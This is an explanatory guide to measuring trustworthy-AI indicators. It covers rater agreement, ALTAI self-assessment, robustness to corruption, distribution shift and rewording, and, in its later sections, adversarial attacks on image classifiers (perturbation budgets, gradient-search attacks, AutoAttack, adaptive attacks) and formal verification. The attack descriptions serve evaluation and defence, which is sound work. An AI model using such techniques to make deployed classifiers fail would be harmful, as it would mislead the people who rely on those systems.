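A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. People often look for at least 0.6, although that is only a convention, and 0.375 is poor by that standard. In the table, at least one rater found fault with 30 explanations, but the raters agreed on only ten of those, which suggests why kappa is low. A KPI on inadequate explanations would therefore depend heavily on who did the rating. The estimate is also rough, since with 100 explanations the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62.

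The usual remedy is to go through the 20 disagreements, find out what each rater took "adequate" to mean, rewrite the anchors and have the raters score new explanations. The team should do this before it records its baseline, or part of the later progress may come from the new wording. A scale with four levels can use weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 less than one between 1 and 4.

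Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose the explanations improve until both raters find 88 adequate and two inadequate, and disagree on ten, five each way. Raw agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement rises to about 0.87, and kappa falls to 0.23. A project should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. A high kappa shows only that the raters agree, and two engineers who know the model well may agree that an explanation is clear even when no patient could follow it.

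### The trouble with assessing oneself

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, object that self-assessment is inherently subjective and that guidelines offer no technique for quantifying trustworthiness. They also warn of ethics-washing, a show of commitment to ethical standards without real action. Checklists make this easy, because a developer could truthfully answer yes to the ALTAI question about explaining decisions to users even if the only explanation were one line on a help page.

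The best evidence on ALTAI's scores comes from a small study published in September 2026, *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*. Three researchers, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, each assessed the product recommender of a Norwegian website for second-hand goods, after practising on one of the seven requirements and discussing their difficulties. Two employees of the company made a fourth assessment together. Transparency scored zero in one researcher's assessment, about 3 in each of the other two researchers' and about 4 in the company's. Robustness and safety scored fairly low in all four.

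The company's high score for transparency looks odd, because it had bought the recommender ready-made and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked. But the company was not simply flattering itself, since its scores were only about 1 to 1.5 on five of the seven requirements, including robustness. Tokas and colleagues attribute the differences partly to expertise, interpretation and missing documentation. They conclude that nobody should read the charts as objective measurements, though they found the questions useful for discussion. The study covers one system and four assessments, and it is better evidence that ALTAI scores are unreliable than that companies tick boxes to look good.

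Using outside raters removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and the expert group itself asks whether independent third parties can audit the system. Outside raters can still disagree, as the three researchers did. They need access to the documentation, and the form should let them answer "cannot tell", so that one rater does not give a low score for missing information while another makes a generous guess.

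Raters can also work without knowing which version they are judging. The skin-lesion team could keep the heat maps from month 1, mix them with those from month 36, remove the dates and ask the raters to judge them all in one sitting. Raters who hope for improvement then cannot favour the new version, and it no longer matters whether they have become stricter over three years. This works less well if the new maps have a different colour scheme, because the raters may guess which are which.

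Finally, the project can attach evidence to every answer, such as a test report, a screenshot or the minutes of a review, and count an answer without evidence as a no. A funder's reviewer could then pick ten answers at random and check them. Collecting evidence takes longer than ticking boxes, so applicants should budget for those hours and for the outside raters' fees.

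## Robustness to noise, new settings and rephrased inputs

A team can often calculate robustness instead of asking people to judge it. It changes the input, runs the system again and counts the correct answers. Owotogbe and colleagues speak of non-adversarial robustness when the change occurs naturally, and of adversarial robustness when somebody makes it on purpose to cause a wrong result. Most tests of non-adversarial robustness use one of these changes:

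- Corruption damages the input itself, for example through blur, noise or heavy compression.
- Distribution shift leaves each input undamaged but brings in a new source, such as another hospital or camera.
- Rewording mostly concerns language models. The user asks for the same thing in different words or in a different layout.

Inputs other than images can also be corrupted, and part of an input may be missing. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes a program that identifies a person's activity from two motion sensors. Its accuracy can fall drastically if one sensor is turned off to save power.

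### Corrupted images

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used software to damage its validation images and published the result as ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of corruption robustness. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital faults (such as pixelation). Each type comes in five severities, from barely visible to devastating, which makes 75 damaged versions of the collection. The scoring works as follows:

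1. Take a model that nobody has trained on these corruptions.
2. For each corruption *c* and severity *s*, record the error rate *E*(*c*, *s*), the share of pictures that the model gets wrong.
3. Add up the five error rates for each corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The result is the corruption error, CE.
4. Average the 15 corruption errors to get the mean corruption error, mCE.

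CE(*c*) = [*E*(*c*, 1) + … + *E*(*c*, 5)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

mCE = [CE(1) + … + CE(15)] ÷ 15

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. A lower mCE is better, and 100% means as many errors as AlexNet. ResNet-50, a later network, has an mCE of 76.7%, which means it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. This is easily misread as the share of pictures it gets wrong. The 76.7% is also an average of scores that range widely, from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur.

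Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, for which they subtract each model's error on undamaged pictures before dividing:

relative CE(*c*) = [sum of *E*(*c*, *s*) − *E*(clean)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

By this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. It gets more damaged pictures right, but its error rate on undamaged ones is much lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), and damage raises its error rate by slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that most of the apparent progress in corruption robustness came from better general accuracy.

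A project that uses ImageNet-C should state which versions of the images and AlexNet error rates it used, because research teams have prepared the data in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability instead of accuracy. They change a picture in tiny steps and count how often the model's answer changes from one step to the next. When they gradually rescaled pictures, ResNet-18 changed its answer in 15.6% of steps. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so the hospitals in the invented skin-lesion project could run it on photographs that nobody has diagnosed. It can't replace an accuracy test, because a program that always answers "benign" would be perfectly stable but miss every malignant lesion.

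### Corruptions that are no longer new

ImageNet contains few blurred or frosted pictures, so ImageNet-C tested how well models trained only on ImageNet handled unfamiliar corruptions. Developers now train many vision models on huge collections of pictures from the web, where blur and compression are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C corruptions are therefore no longer new to such models. The researchers easily found similar pictures in LAION-400M, one of these collections. A good ImageNet-C score could now mean that a model generalises well or just that its training data included the same kinds of corruption.

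For the LAION-C benchmark, Li and colleagues designed six highly artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five intensities, and models sort the pictures into 16 broad categories. Many of the 58 models they tested had similarly high scores on a matching version of ImageNet-C but very different scores on LAION-C.

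Training one large model on the distortions themselves, to check that the task was possible, raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers. A project can therefore raise a robustness score a great deal by training on the test's distortions, so a KPI should forbid this or at least require the team to disclose it.

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich called image classifiers "decidedly subhuman" at handling corrupted images. Li and colleagues later showed 19 people distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each, and the best models matched or beat the best participants on most distortions. The participants did better on pictures distorted by the strongest vertical lines.

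LAION-C's distortions are novel but unrealistic, since patients won't send mosaic images to the skin-lesion app. Researchers studying how models generalise need distortions that the model has never seen, but the hospitals need a model that copes with blurred photographs. Blurred lesion photographs are still a fair test for the hospitals, because it doesn't matter to them whether the model learned to handle blur from the web.

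### New hospitals, new cameras and small groups

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that occur in the real world. The table shows how models with standard training performed on four of them.

| Task | Change | Measure | Comparison score | Score under the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
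| Identifying animals in photographs | New automatic cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Detecting toxic online comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |

(Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and gives rare animals the same weight as common ones.)

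These drops are larger than usual because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops and left out others where the change did little harm, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. They also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. These mostly did no better than standard training, except on the toxic comments, where one method raised the worst group's score from 56.0% to 70.0%. The models are several years old, but an applicant who promises to close such a gap completely should have a good reason.

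Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of several groups that the evaluators have defined. In the skin-lesion project, the 87% accuracy on clinic photographs could come from 90% on 900 photographs of lighter skin and 60% on 100 photographs of darker skin:

(0.90 × 900 + 0.60 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 0.87

The worst-group accuracy would then be 60%. It is much less certain than the average, with an interval of about ten points either way, because it rests on only 100 photographs. If the team divides patients into dozens of small groups, one of them will do badly by chance. The team should therefore name the groups in advance and collect enough photographs from each.

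A model's performance may drop on new data because the data are harder, not just because they are unfamiliar. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which farmers in some regions plant more densely, making the heads hard to tell apart even for a model trained there. To check for this, they also trained a model on a mixture of old and new data where they could, and tested it on the same new data.

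The hospitals could do this too, using phone photographs of patients who are not in the test set. Suppose the model trained on the mixture gets 83% of the phone photographs right, compared with 74% for the original model. The unfamiliar camera and hospital would account for about nine points of the 13-point gap between 87% and 74%, and harder pictures would account for the other four. More varied training data could plausibly recover the nine points, but probably not the other four.

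### When the metrics disagree

Suppose a team has to choose between two models. Corruption reduces model A's accuracy from 95% to 76% and model B's from 80% to 72%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under corruption | 76% | 72% | A | How often the model is right in these conditions |
| Drop in accuracy | 19 points | 8 points | B | How many correct answers per 100 the corruption costs |
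| Share of accuracy kept | 76 ÷ 95 = 80% | 72 ÷ 80 = 90% | B | How much of its ordinary performance the model retains |

A hospital that has to pick one of them should take A. If a share *p* of its photographs is corrupted in the same way as in the test, the models' overall accuracy (in per cent) is:

A: 95 − 19*p*

B: 80 − 8*p*

B would overtake A only if *p* were above 15 ÷ 11, or about 1.36, but *p* cannot be more than 1. B's smaller drop does mean its ordinary test score is a better guide to how it will do on damaged photographs. It may also interest researchers studying what makes a model degrade slowly.

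Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use a similar pair of models and would call the one with the smaller drop more robust, even though it gets fewer shifted pictures right. But they don't simply rank models by their drop. They compare each model's accuracy under the shift with what one would expect from its ordinary accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

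effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted from ordinary accuracy

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many ordinary models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them with standard training. Among those 78, accuracy on the original test pictures almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected set. Suppose a similar line predicts 78% accuracy under corruption for model A, which has 95% ordinary accuracy, and 62% for model B, which has 80%. If A actually scores 76% under corruption and B scores 72%, A's effective robustness is 76 − 78 = −2 points and B's is 72 − 62 = +10 points.

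Effective robustness helps show whether a training method adds anything beyond general accuracy. It would be risky as a project's only KPI, because it can rise while the model gets worse. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on difficult video frames. Yet among models of one common design, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate than those without it.

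A project with a single model also has no trend line to compare it with. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar trends in many other datasets, but weaker ones in the tumour data from different hospitals and under some artificial corruptions. A medical project is therefore usually better off reporting ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the shift side by side.

### Whether artificial corruption predicts failure in use

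Artificial corruptions cost less than collecting data from a new hospital, and a team can repeat them exactly, but they may not show how robust a model will be there. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared models' robustness to artificial corruptions with their effective robustness on the newly collected photographs. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Some corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than others, but training a model on them did not make it substantially more robust to the new photographs. The correlation may be different for today's models.

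Artificial damage is more informative when it imitates a real fault. Koh and colleagues mention earlier work in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved accuracy on naturally blurred photographs. They also cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. Because phone cameras produce blur, the skin-lesion team could reasonably test artificial blur every month, as long as it also tests real photographs from the third hospital at the start and end of the project.

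### Rewording a question

Benchmarks usually contain each question in only one wording, so a model's score depends partly on that wording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three benchmarks. Another model discarded versions whose answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight openly available models of modest size then answered all of them.

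One of the eight, Phi-4, got 93.4% of the school maths problems right in their original wording. It solved 38.2% of the problems in every wording and 99.2% in at least one. Phi-4 correctly answered a problem about the total thickness of four books when the question was extremely polite and when the question mentioned an artist's studio. When the same facts came as a series of questions, it replied that it did not have enough information.

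A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The 38.2% therefore doesn't mean that a typical rewording more than halves the model's accuracy. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more correct answers through rewording than they gain, but this is partly because a model at 93% accuracy has only seven percentage points left to gain.

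The measurement also depends on which models write, check and score the reworded versions. In the main experiment, the tested models failed at least one rewording of 45.9% of the problems on average. When other models did the writing, checking and scoring, the figure was 34% to 36%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. Thakur and colleagues have not compared the scoring with human judgement.

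Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, think that researchers have exaggerated how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions. With conventional automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. Much of the variation came from the scoring software, which could not recognise correct answers in an unexpected form.

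Thakur and colleagues also used a language model as judge, so rigid scoring cannot explain their results. But they reworded the questions themselves and counted changes in individual answers, which can cancel out in an average. Hua and colleagues' own data contain such changes. When people checked a sample of the answers, the verdict (right or wrong) was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied with the template for the other 27%.

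When language models are used as judges, their verdicts can depend on the wording of their instructions, a problem studied in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Hua and colleagues found almost identical results with two different judges, but a project should still keep the judge and its instructions fixed.

Rewording benchmark questions seems to affect models' scores more than their rankings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports results for 34 models on paraphrased questions from several benchmarks. On one general-knowledge benchmark, 28 models did worse than with the original questions and only one did better, but across the benchmarks the models stayed in largely the same order. Stable rankings are little help to a project that has promised a particular score.

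Newer models are still sensitive to rewording, at least on open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models invent. Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 with the usual prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. It was the most sensitive model in the comparison, and some of the difference may be due to chance because there were only ten creatures per rewording.

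A team cannot tell which wording of a prompt will lower a model's performance most just by reading the candidates. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which even strong models did much worse with their worst prompts, which were often unpredictable. A chatbot project could instead collect ten wordings of each test question, preferably from real users, and report both the average accuracy and the share of questions that the chatbot gets right in all ten wordings. The number of wordings has to stay the same throughout the project, because getting ten out of ten right is harder than getting five out of five.

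### What a project should report

For corruption, a project should publish the accuracy at each severity as well as the average. Models A and B could have reached their averages of 76% and 72% like this:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 93% | 89% | 82% | 68% | 48% | 76% |
| Model B | 79% | 77% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 72% |

A is better on average and much better on lightly damaged photographs, but B is slightly ahead at severity 4 and far ahead at severity 5. If most of the photographs in use are as bad as those at severity 5, the hospital should choose B. The team can check this by comparing a sample of real phone photographs with the test pictures. It should also report the worst group's accuracy and size, since damage may affect some patients' photographs more than others.

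The Commission also wants systems to recognise when they are outside the conditions they were built for. Owotogbe and colleagues list two ways to deal with this after deployment: estimating how confident or uncertain a prediction is, and rejecting some predictions. The skin-lesion app might decline to diagnose the 200 phone photographs it is least confident about and refer those patients to a dermatologist. Suppose it would have got 124 of them wrong and 76 right. It gets 664 of the remaining 800 right, so its accuracy rises from 74% to 83%. The project would seem to have met its 82% target without improving the classifier, so it must report the share of rejected cases next to the accuracy on the rest.

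Low confidence is a convenient but unreliable warning sign, because a model can be very confident about a photograph unlike anything in its training data. The team therefore still needs a larger version of the test with photographs within and outside the app's limits. Twenty photographs of each kind may be enough to judge whether a warning is clear. A numerical KPI needs several hundred, because a detection rate of 90% measured on 20 photographs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

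When unsuitable photographs are rare, most of the app's warnings can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose the app flags 90% of unsuitable photographs and 5% of suitable ones, and 100 of the 10,000 photographs it receives are unsuitable. It will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its warnings will be false, and staff may start to ignore them. The team should estimate how common unsuitable photographs are in practice before deciding how many false warnings to accept.

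## Robustness to deliberate attack

An attacker looks for a change to a photograph that will make one particular model fail, whereas fog or a new camera changes the photograph in the same way whichever model receives it. The attacker's change may be too small for a person to notice. RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by how well they resist such attacks. Its most widely reported test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, such as ships and frogs. A model with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 0% of the altered ones.

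Corruption scores are averages, so a model that handles 74 of ImageNet-C's 75 corruptions gets nearly full credit, even though an attacker would choose the one it fails on. Tests of adversarial robustness therefore measure the worst case. A model gets credit for an image only if it correctly classifies every version the attacker is allowed to produce.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and may change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model, including all its parameters. Researchers call this the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box tests are useful because attackers may have access to the whole model, since a phone app can contain a complete copy, and because a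 good white-box result still holds if somebody leaks the model later.

The rest of the threat model is the perturbation budget, which limits how far the attacker may change the input. Digital colour pictures store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. In the CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, a budget researchers write as 8/255. A value of 120 can become any whole number from 112 to 128. A CIFAR-10 picture measures only 32 by 32 pixels, but that makes 3,072 numbers, and the attacker may change all of them at once. If each can take 17 values, one picture has 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can try them all.

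An ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single number in the input. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A model can do well under one budget and badly under another. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. It classified about 67% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only about 8% under an ℓ1 budget large enough to switch twelve colour values from zero to full. A project's report of "67% robust accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless it names the budget.

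Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier research, where they were chosen so that no allowed change alters the correct answer. They regard robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes that the ranking is a good key indicator for practical applications. In its experiments, even simple detectors caught almost all images altered under the 8/255 budget, while other attacks were about as successful and much harder to detect. The paper also argues that results on tiny images do not carry over well to larger ones.

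The hospitals in the invented skin-lesion project would have to choose their own perturbation budget and ask dermatologists to confirm that changes within it don't alter their diagnoses. They would also need to explain who might attack the app. For example, a patient might try to make the model classify a harmless lesion as malignant to get an earlier appointment. This attack is easier if patients upload picture files than if the app sends each photograph straight from the camera to the model.

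### Why the truth lies between two measurements

Robust accuracy, as projects report it, is a simple fraction:

robust accuracy = cases still right under the strongest attack tried ÷ all test cases

The quantity that people would like to know covers every allowed change, including those that nobody tried. For *n* test cases it is:

true robust accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*) = *yᵢ* for every *δ* in Δ]

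Here *f* is the model, *xᵢ* an input, *yᵢ* its correct answer, *δ* a change to the input and Δ the set of allowed changes. The bracket is 1 if the model is right under every allowed change and 0 otherwise. Calculating this exactly is usually impossible in practice for a large model.

An attack that makes the model fail on a photograph settles the matter, because one failure is enough. An attack that fails settles nothing, since a better one might succeed. Robust accuracy can therefore be too high but never too low for the pictures in the test. With a mathematical proof it is the other way round. If a tool proves that no allowed change can alter a correct answer, the photograph certainly counts as robust. If the tool finds no proof, the photograph may still be robust. Certified accuracy, the share of cases with such a proof, can thus be too low but never too high, as long as the proofs are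 correct:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack

Suppose the skin-lesion classifier gets 870 of its 1,000 clinic photographs right. Attacks change the answer on 350 of these, leaving 520. A verification tool proves 300 of the 520 to be safe and runs out of time on the other 220. True robust accuracy is therefore between 30% and 52%. A stronger attack could lower the upper figure, and a better tool could raise the lower one, even if the classifier stayed the same.

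Croce and colleagues measure only the upper bound on robustness. They note that it is typically much closer to the true value than the lower bound, because proofs often severely underestimate robustness, especially for models not trained with proofs in mind.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

An attack on an image classifier is usually a search. The software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each colour value would push the model towards a wrong answer. It moves the values a little in that direction and repeats the process, keeping the changes within the allowed limit. The search can get stuck, or the tester can choose the wrong step size, and either problem can make a weak model look strong.

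AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four attacks one after another. Two are searches of the kind just described, which adjust their own step sizes and differ in how they measure the model's closeness to an error. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong answer. The fourth is a black-box attack, so it can succeed where information from inside the model is misleading. Each attack runs only on the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The tester has no settings to tune, which makes it harder to get a flattering result by accident.

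RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They use all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and a fixed set of 5,000 images for ImageNet, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and colleagues exclude from the benchmark models that give an attack no gradient to follow, models that make random choices and models that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. In their view, these designs often make the usual attacks fail without making the model much more robust. They concede that the exclusions may bias the ranking.

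The table shows five entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026, all for a budget of 8/255. "Best known" is the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for the model, and RobustBench ranks models by this figure.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| Leader's model with MeanSparse added (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
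| Neural-ODE defence (2021) | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Reference model (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 2018 reference model was trained adversarially, which means that it was attacked during training and taught the right answers for the altered pictures. Robust accuracy has since risen by almost 30 points. The leading model reached this level with 300 million synthetic pictures in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. A hospital with a few thousand lesion photographs is unlikely to match this gain.

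The table has no entries from after 2024, perhaps because progress has slowed or because researchers have stopped submitting their models. A project that promises to "match the state of the art on RobustBench" is therefore aiming at a result that was about two years old in 2026. Its application should name the entry it means.

### Tests made for one defence

A developer who knows that everyone will use AutoAttack can, even unintentionally, build a model that withstands AutoAttack but few other attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. AutoAttack also gives a warning when its result may be unreliable.

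MeanSparse, an add-on for trained models, illustrates why these tests matter. Its developers tried it on two models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and one from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

| Original model | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, tailored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
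| CIFAR-10, fourth place | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the MeanSparse add-on seemed to improve all three models by one to two points. Under the tailored test, all three scored lower than the original models had under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, this put MeanSparse 0.61 points behind first place, a gap small enough that chance in the choice of pictures could matter. These results leave no evidence that MeanSparse improves robust accuracy. They do not prove that it does harm either, because a new test could also lower the original models' scores.

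The neural-ODE defence lost more accuracy under further testing. Its developers took a model with 66.56% robust accuracy and added a component based on a differential equation, meant to steer disturbed inputs back to stable points. The defended model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Testers then altered pictures to fool the original model and showed them to the defended one, whose score fell to 64.20%. Of the 10,000 pictures, 708 had counted as robust only because AutoAttack had not found a change that fooled the defended model.

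The leader has the same score in both columns, which could mean either that tailored tests failed to lower it or that nobody submitted any. A project should therefore report who tried to break its system, how long they had and whether they knew how the defence worked.

### Attacks that are weaker than they look

A standard attack can give different results depending on who runs it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of models. They built it because researchers had compared attacks that were tested on different models, used rewritten code that nobody had checked against the original, and allowed some attacks much more computing time than others.

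AttackBench gives every attack the same number of queries, meaning calculations with the model. It then compares the attack with the best result that any attack in the collection achieved on each picture. The comparison uses a curve of robust accuracy against the budget, because an attack may be good at small budgets and poor at large ones. A stronger attack pushes the curve down faster and leaves less area beneath it. If *A* is the ordinary accuracy and *B* is the budget at which the best attacks bring robust accuracy to zero, an attack's score for one model is:

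optimality = (*A* × *B* − area under this attack's curve) ÷ (*A* × *B* − area under the best curve)

A hypothetical model has 90% ordinary accuracy, and its robust accuracy reaches zero at a budget of 20/255. In units of 1/255, *A* × *B* is 0.90 × 20 = 18. If the area is 8 under the best curve and 12 under the tested attack's curve, the attack's optimality is (18 − 12) ÷ (18 − 8), or 60%. A score of 100% would mean that the attack matched the best in the collection, although an attack outside the collection could still be better.

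Cinà and colleagues report on 102 attacks, counting different implementations of the same method separately. APGD, the kind of search that AutoAttack uses, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and how the software measures errors. A project that switched from the first library to the second between month 1 and month 36 could report a large gain in robustness for an unchanged model. For a KPI, the team therefore has to record the library, its version and the number of queries along with the name of the attack.

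### A curve instead of a single budget

A single robust accuracy also hides what happens at other budgets. These two models are invented:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 94% | 87% | 79% | 60% | 33% | 12% |
| Model D | 86% | 80% | 74% | 57% | 42% | 29% |

A leaderboard with a budget of 8/255 would put C first. But a buyer who expects cruder, more visible changes should prefer D, which still gets 29% of the pictures right at 16/255.

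Scionis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AttackBench, looked for such reversals among real models. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places as the ℓ∞ budget varied. The leaderboards are more reliable than these figures suggest, because some reshuffling is inevitable at very small budgets, where the ranking mostly follows ordinary accuracy, and at very large ones, where most models' accuracy under attack is close to zero. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the researchers saw only one pair of models change places beyond the standard budget.

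They also propose their own sets of attacks, which estimate the whole curve. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, these were on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack on 13 models that they had not used to choose the attacks. Under ℓ2 budgets, they lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. The sets contain no black-box attacks, so they are less suitable for defences that hide information from the search.

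A robust accuracy curve can be used to check the test itself. At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, so robust accuracy must fall to zero unless the model gives every picture the same answer. If it stays at 20% for a model that gives varied answers, the attack is faulty. A curve can also save time in monthly monitoring, because more queries can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues point out that if a short test puts a new model's curve below the old model's fully tested curve, a longer test cannot change the finding that the new model is less robust.

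### Proving that no allowed change works

Verification tools calculate the range of outputs a model could produce across all allowed inputs. The most common technique is bound propagation, in which the tool starts with the range of each input value and works out, layer by layer, the range of every number inside the model. If the lowest possible score for the correct answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other answer, no allowed change to the input can change the model's answer.

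A toy classifier shows how this works. Its only input is the brightness *x* of a photograph, here 0.50, and the attacker may change it by 0.03 either way. The classifier calculates two scores and answers with the higher one:

malignant score = 4*x* − 0.9, which ranges from 0.98 to 1.22

benign score = 2*x*, which ranges from 0.94 to 1.06

The correct answer is malignant. Its lowest score, 0.98, is below the highest benign score, 1.06, so the tool cannot prove from these ranges that the answer is safe, although it is. The malignant score is lowest when *x* is 0.47 and the benign score is highest when *x* is 0.53, and a photograph cannot have both values at once. If the tool also keeps track of the formulas, it can subtract the benign score from the malignant score and get 2*x* − 0.9, which is never less than 0.04.

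Real networks contain many bends where such formulas are only approximate, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. Tools then divide the problem into smaller ones, a technique called branch and bound. In the toy example, the simple ranges are enough to show that the malignant score is always higher once the tool has split the brightness values into three pieces, 0.47 to 0.485, 0.485 to 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.53. A network with thousands of inputs may need an enormous number of pieces, which is why tools run out of time.

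### The verification competition

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. The properties include robustness to small changes in pictures and whether a model's predictions for a power grid respect the grid's limits. In the 2025 round, participants had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

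The latest results, from July 2026, cover 13 tools and 3,618 tasks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation that tracks formulas with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second. Developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. A deliberately simple program that runs an attack and then bound propagation, without splitting, finished ninth, ahead of four other tools.

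These rankings do not measure how robust the networks are. For the tasks with vision transformers, a common modern type of image model, the benchmark's organisers removed most pictures on which an attack had succeeded and those that a basic method could easily prove robust. The share of remaining tasks that a tool solves is therefore not the model's certified accuracy. The two networks were also far from typical products, with fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers each and about 60% ordinary accuracy. The budget was 1/255, an eighth of RobustBench's. The competition included a network with 138 million adjustable numbers, but in only 18 tasks, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel.

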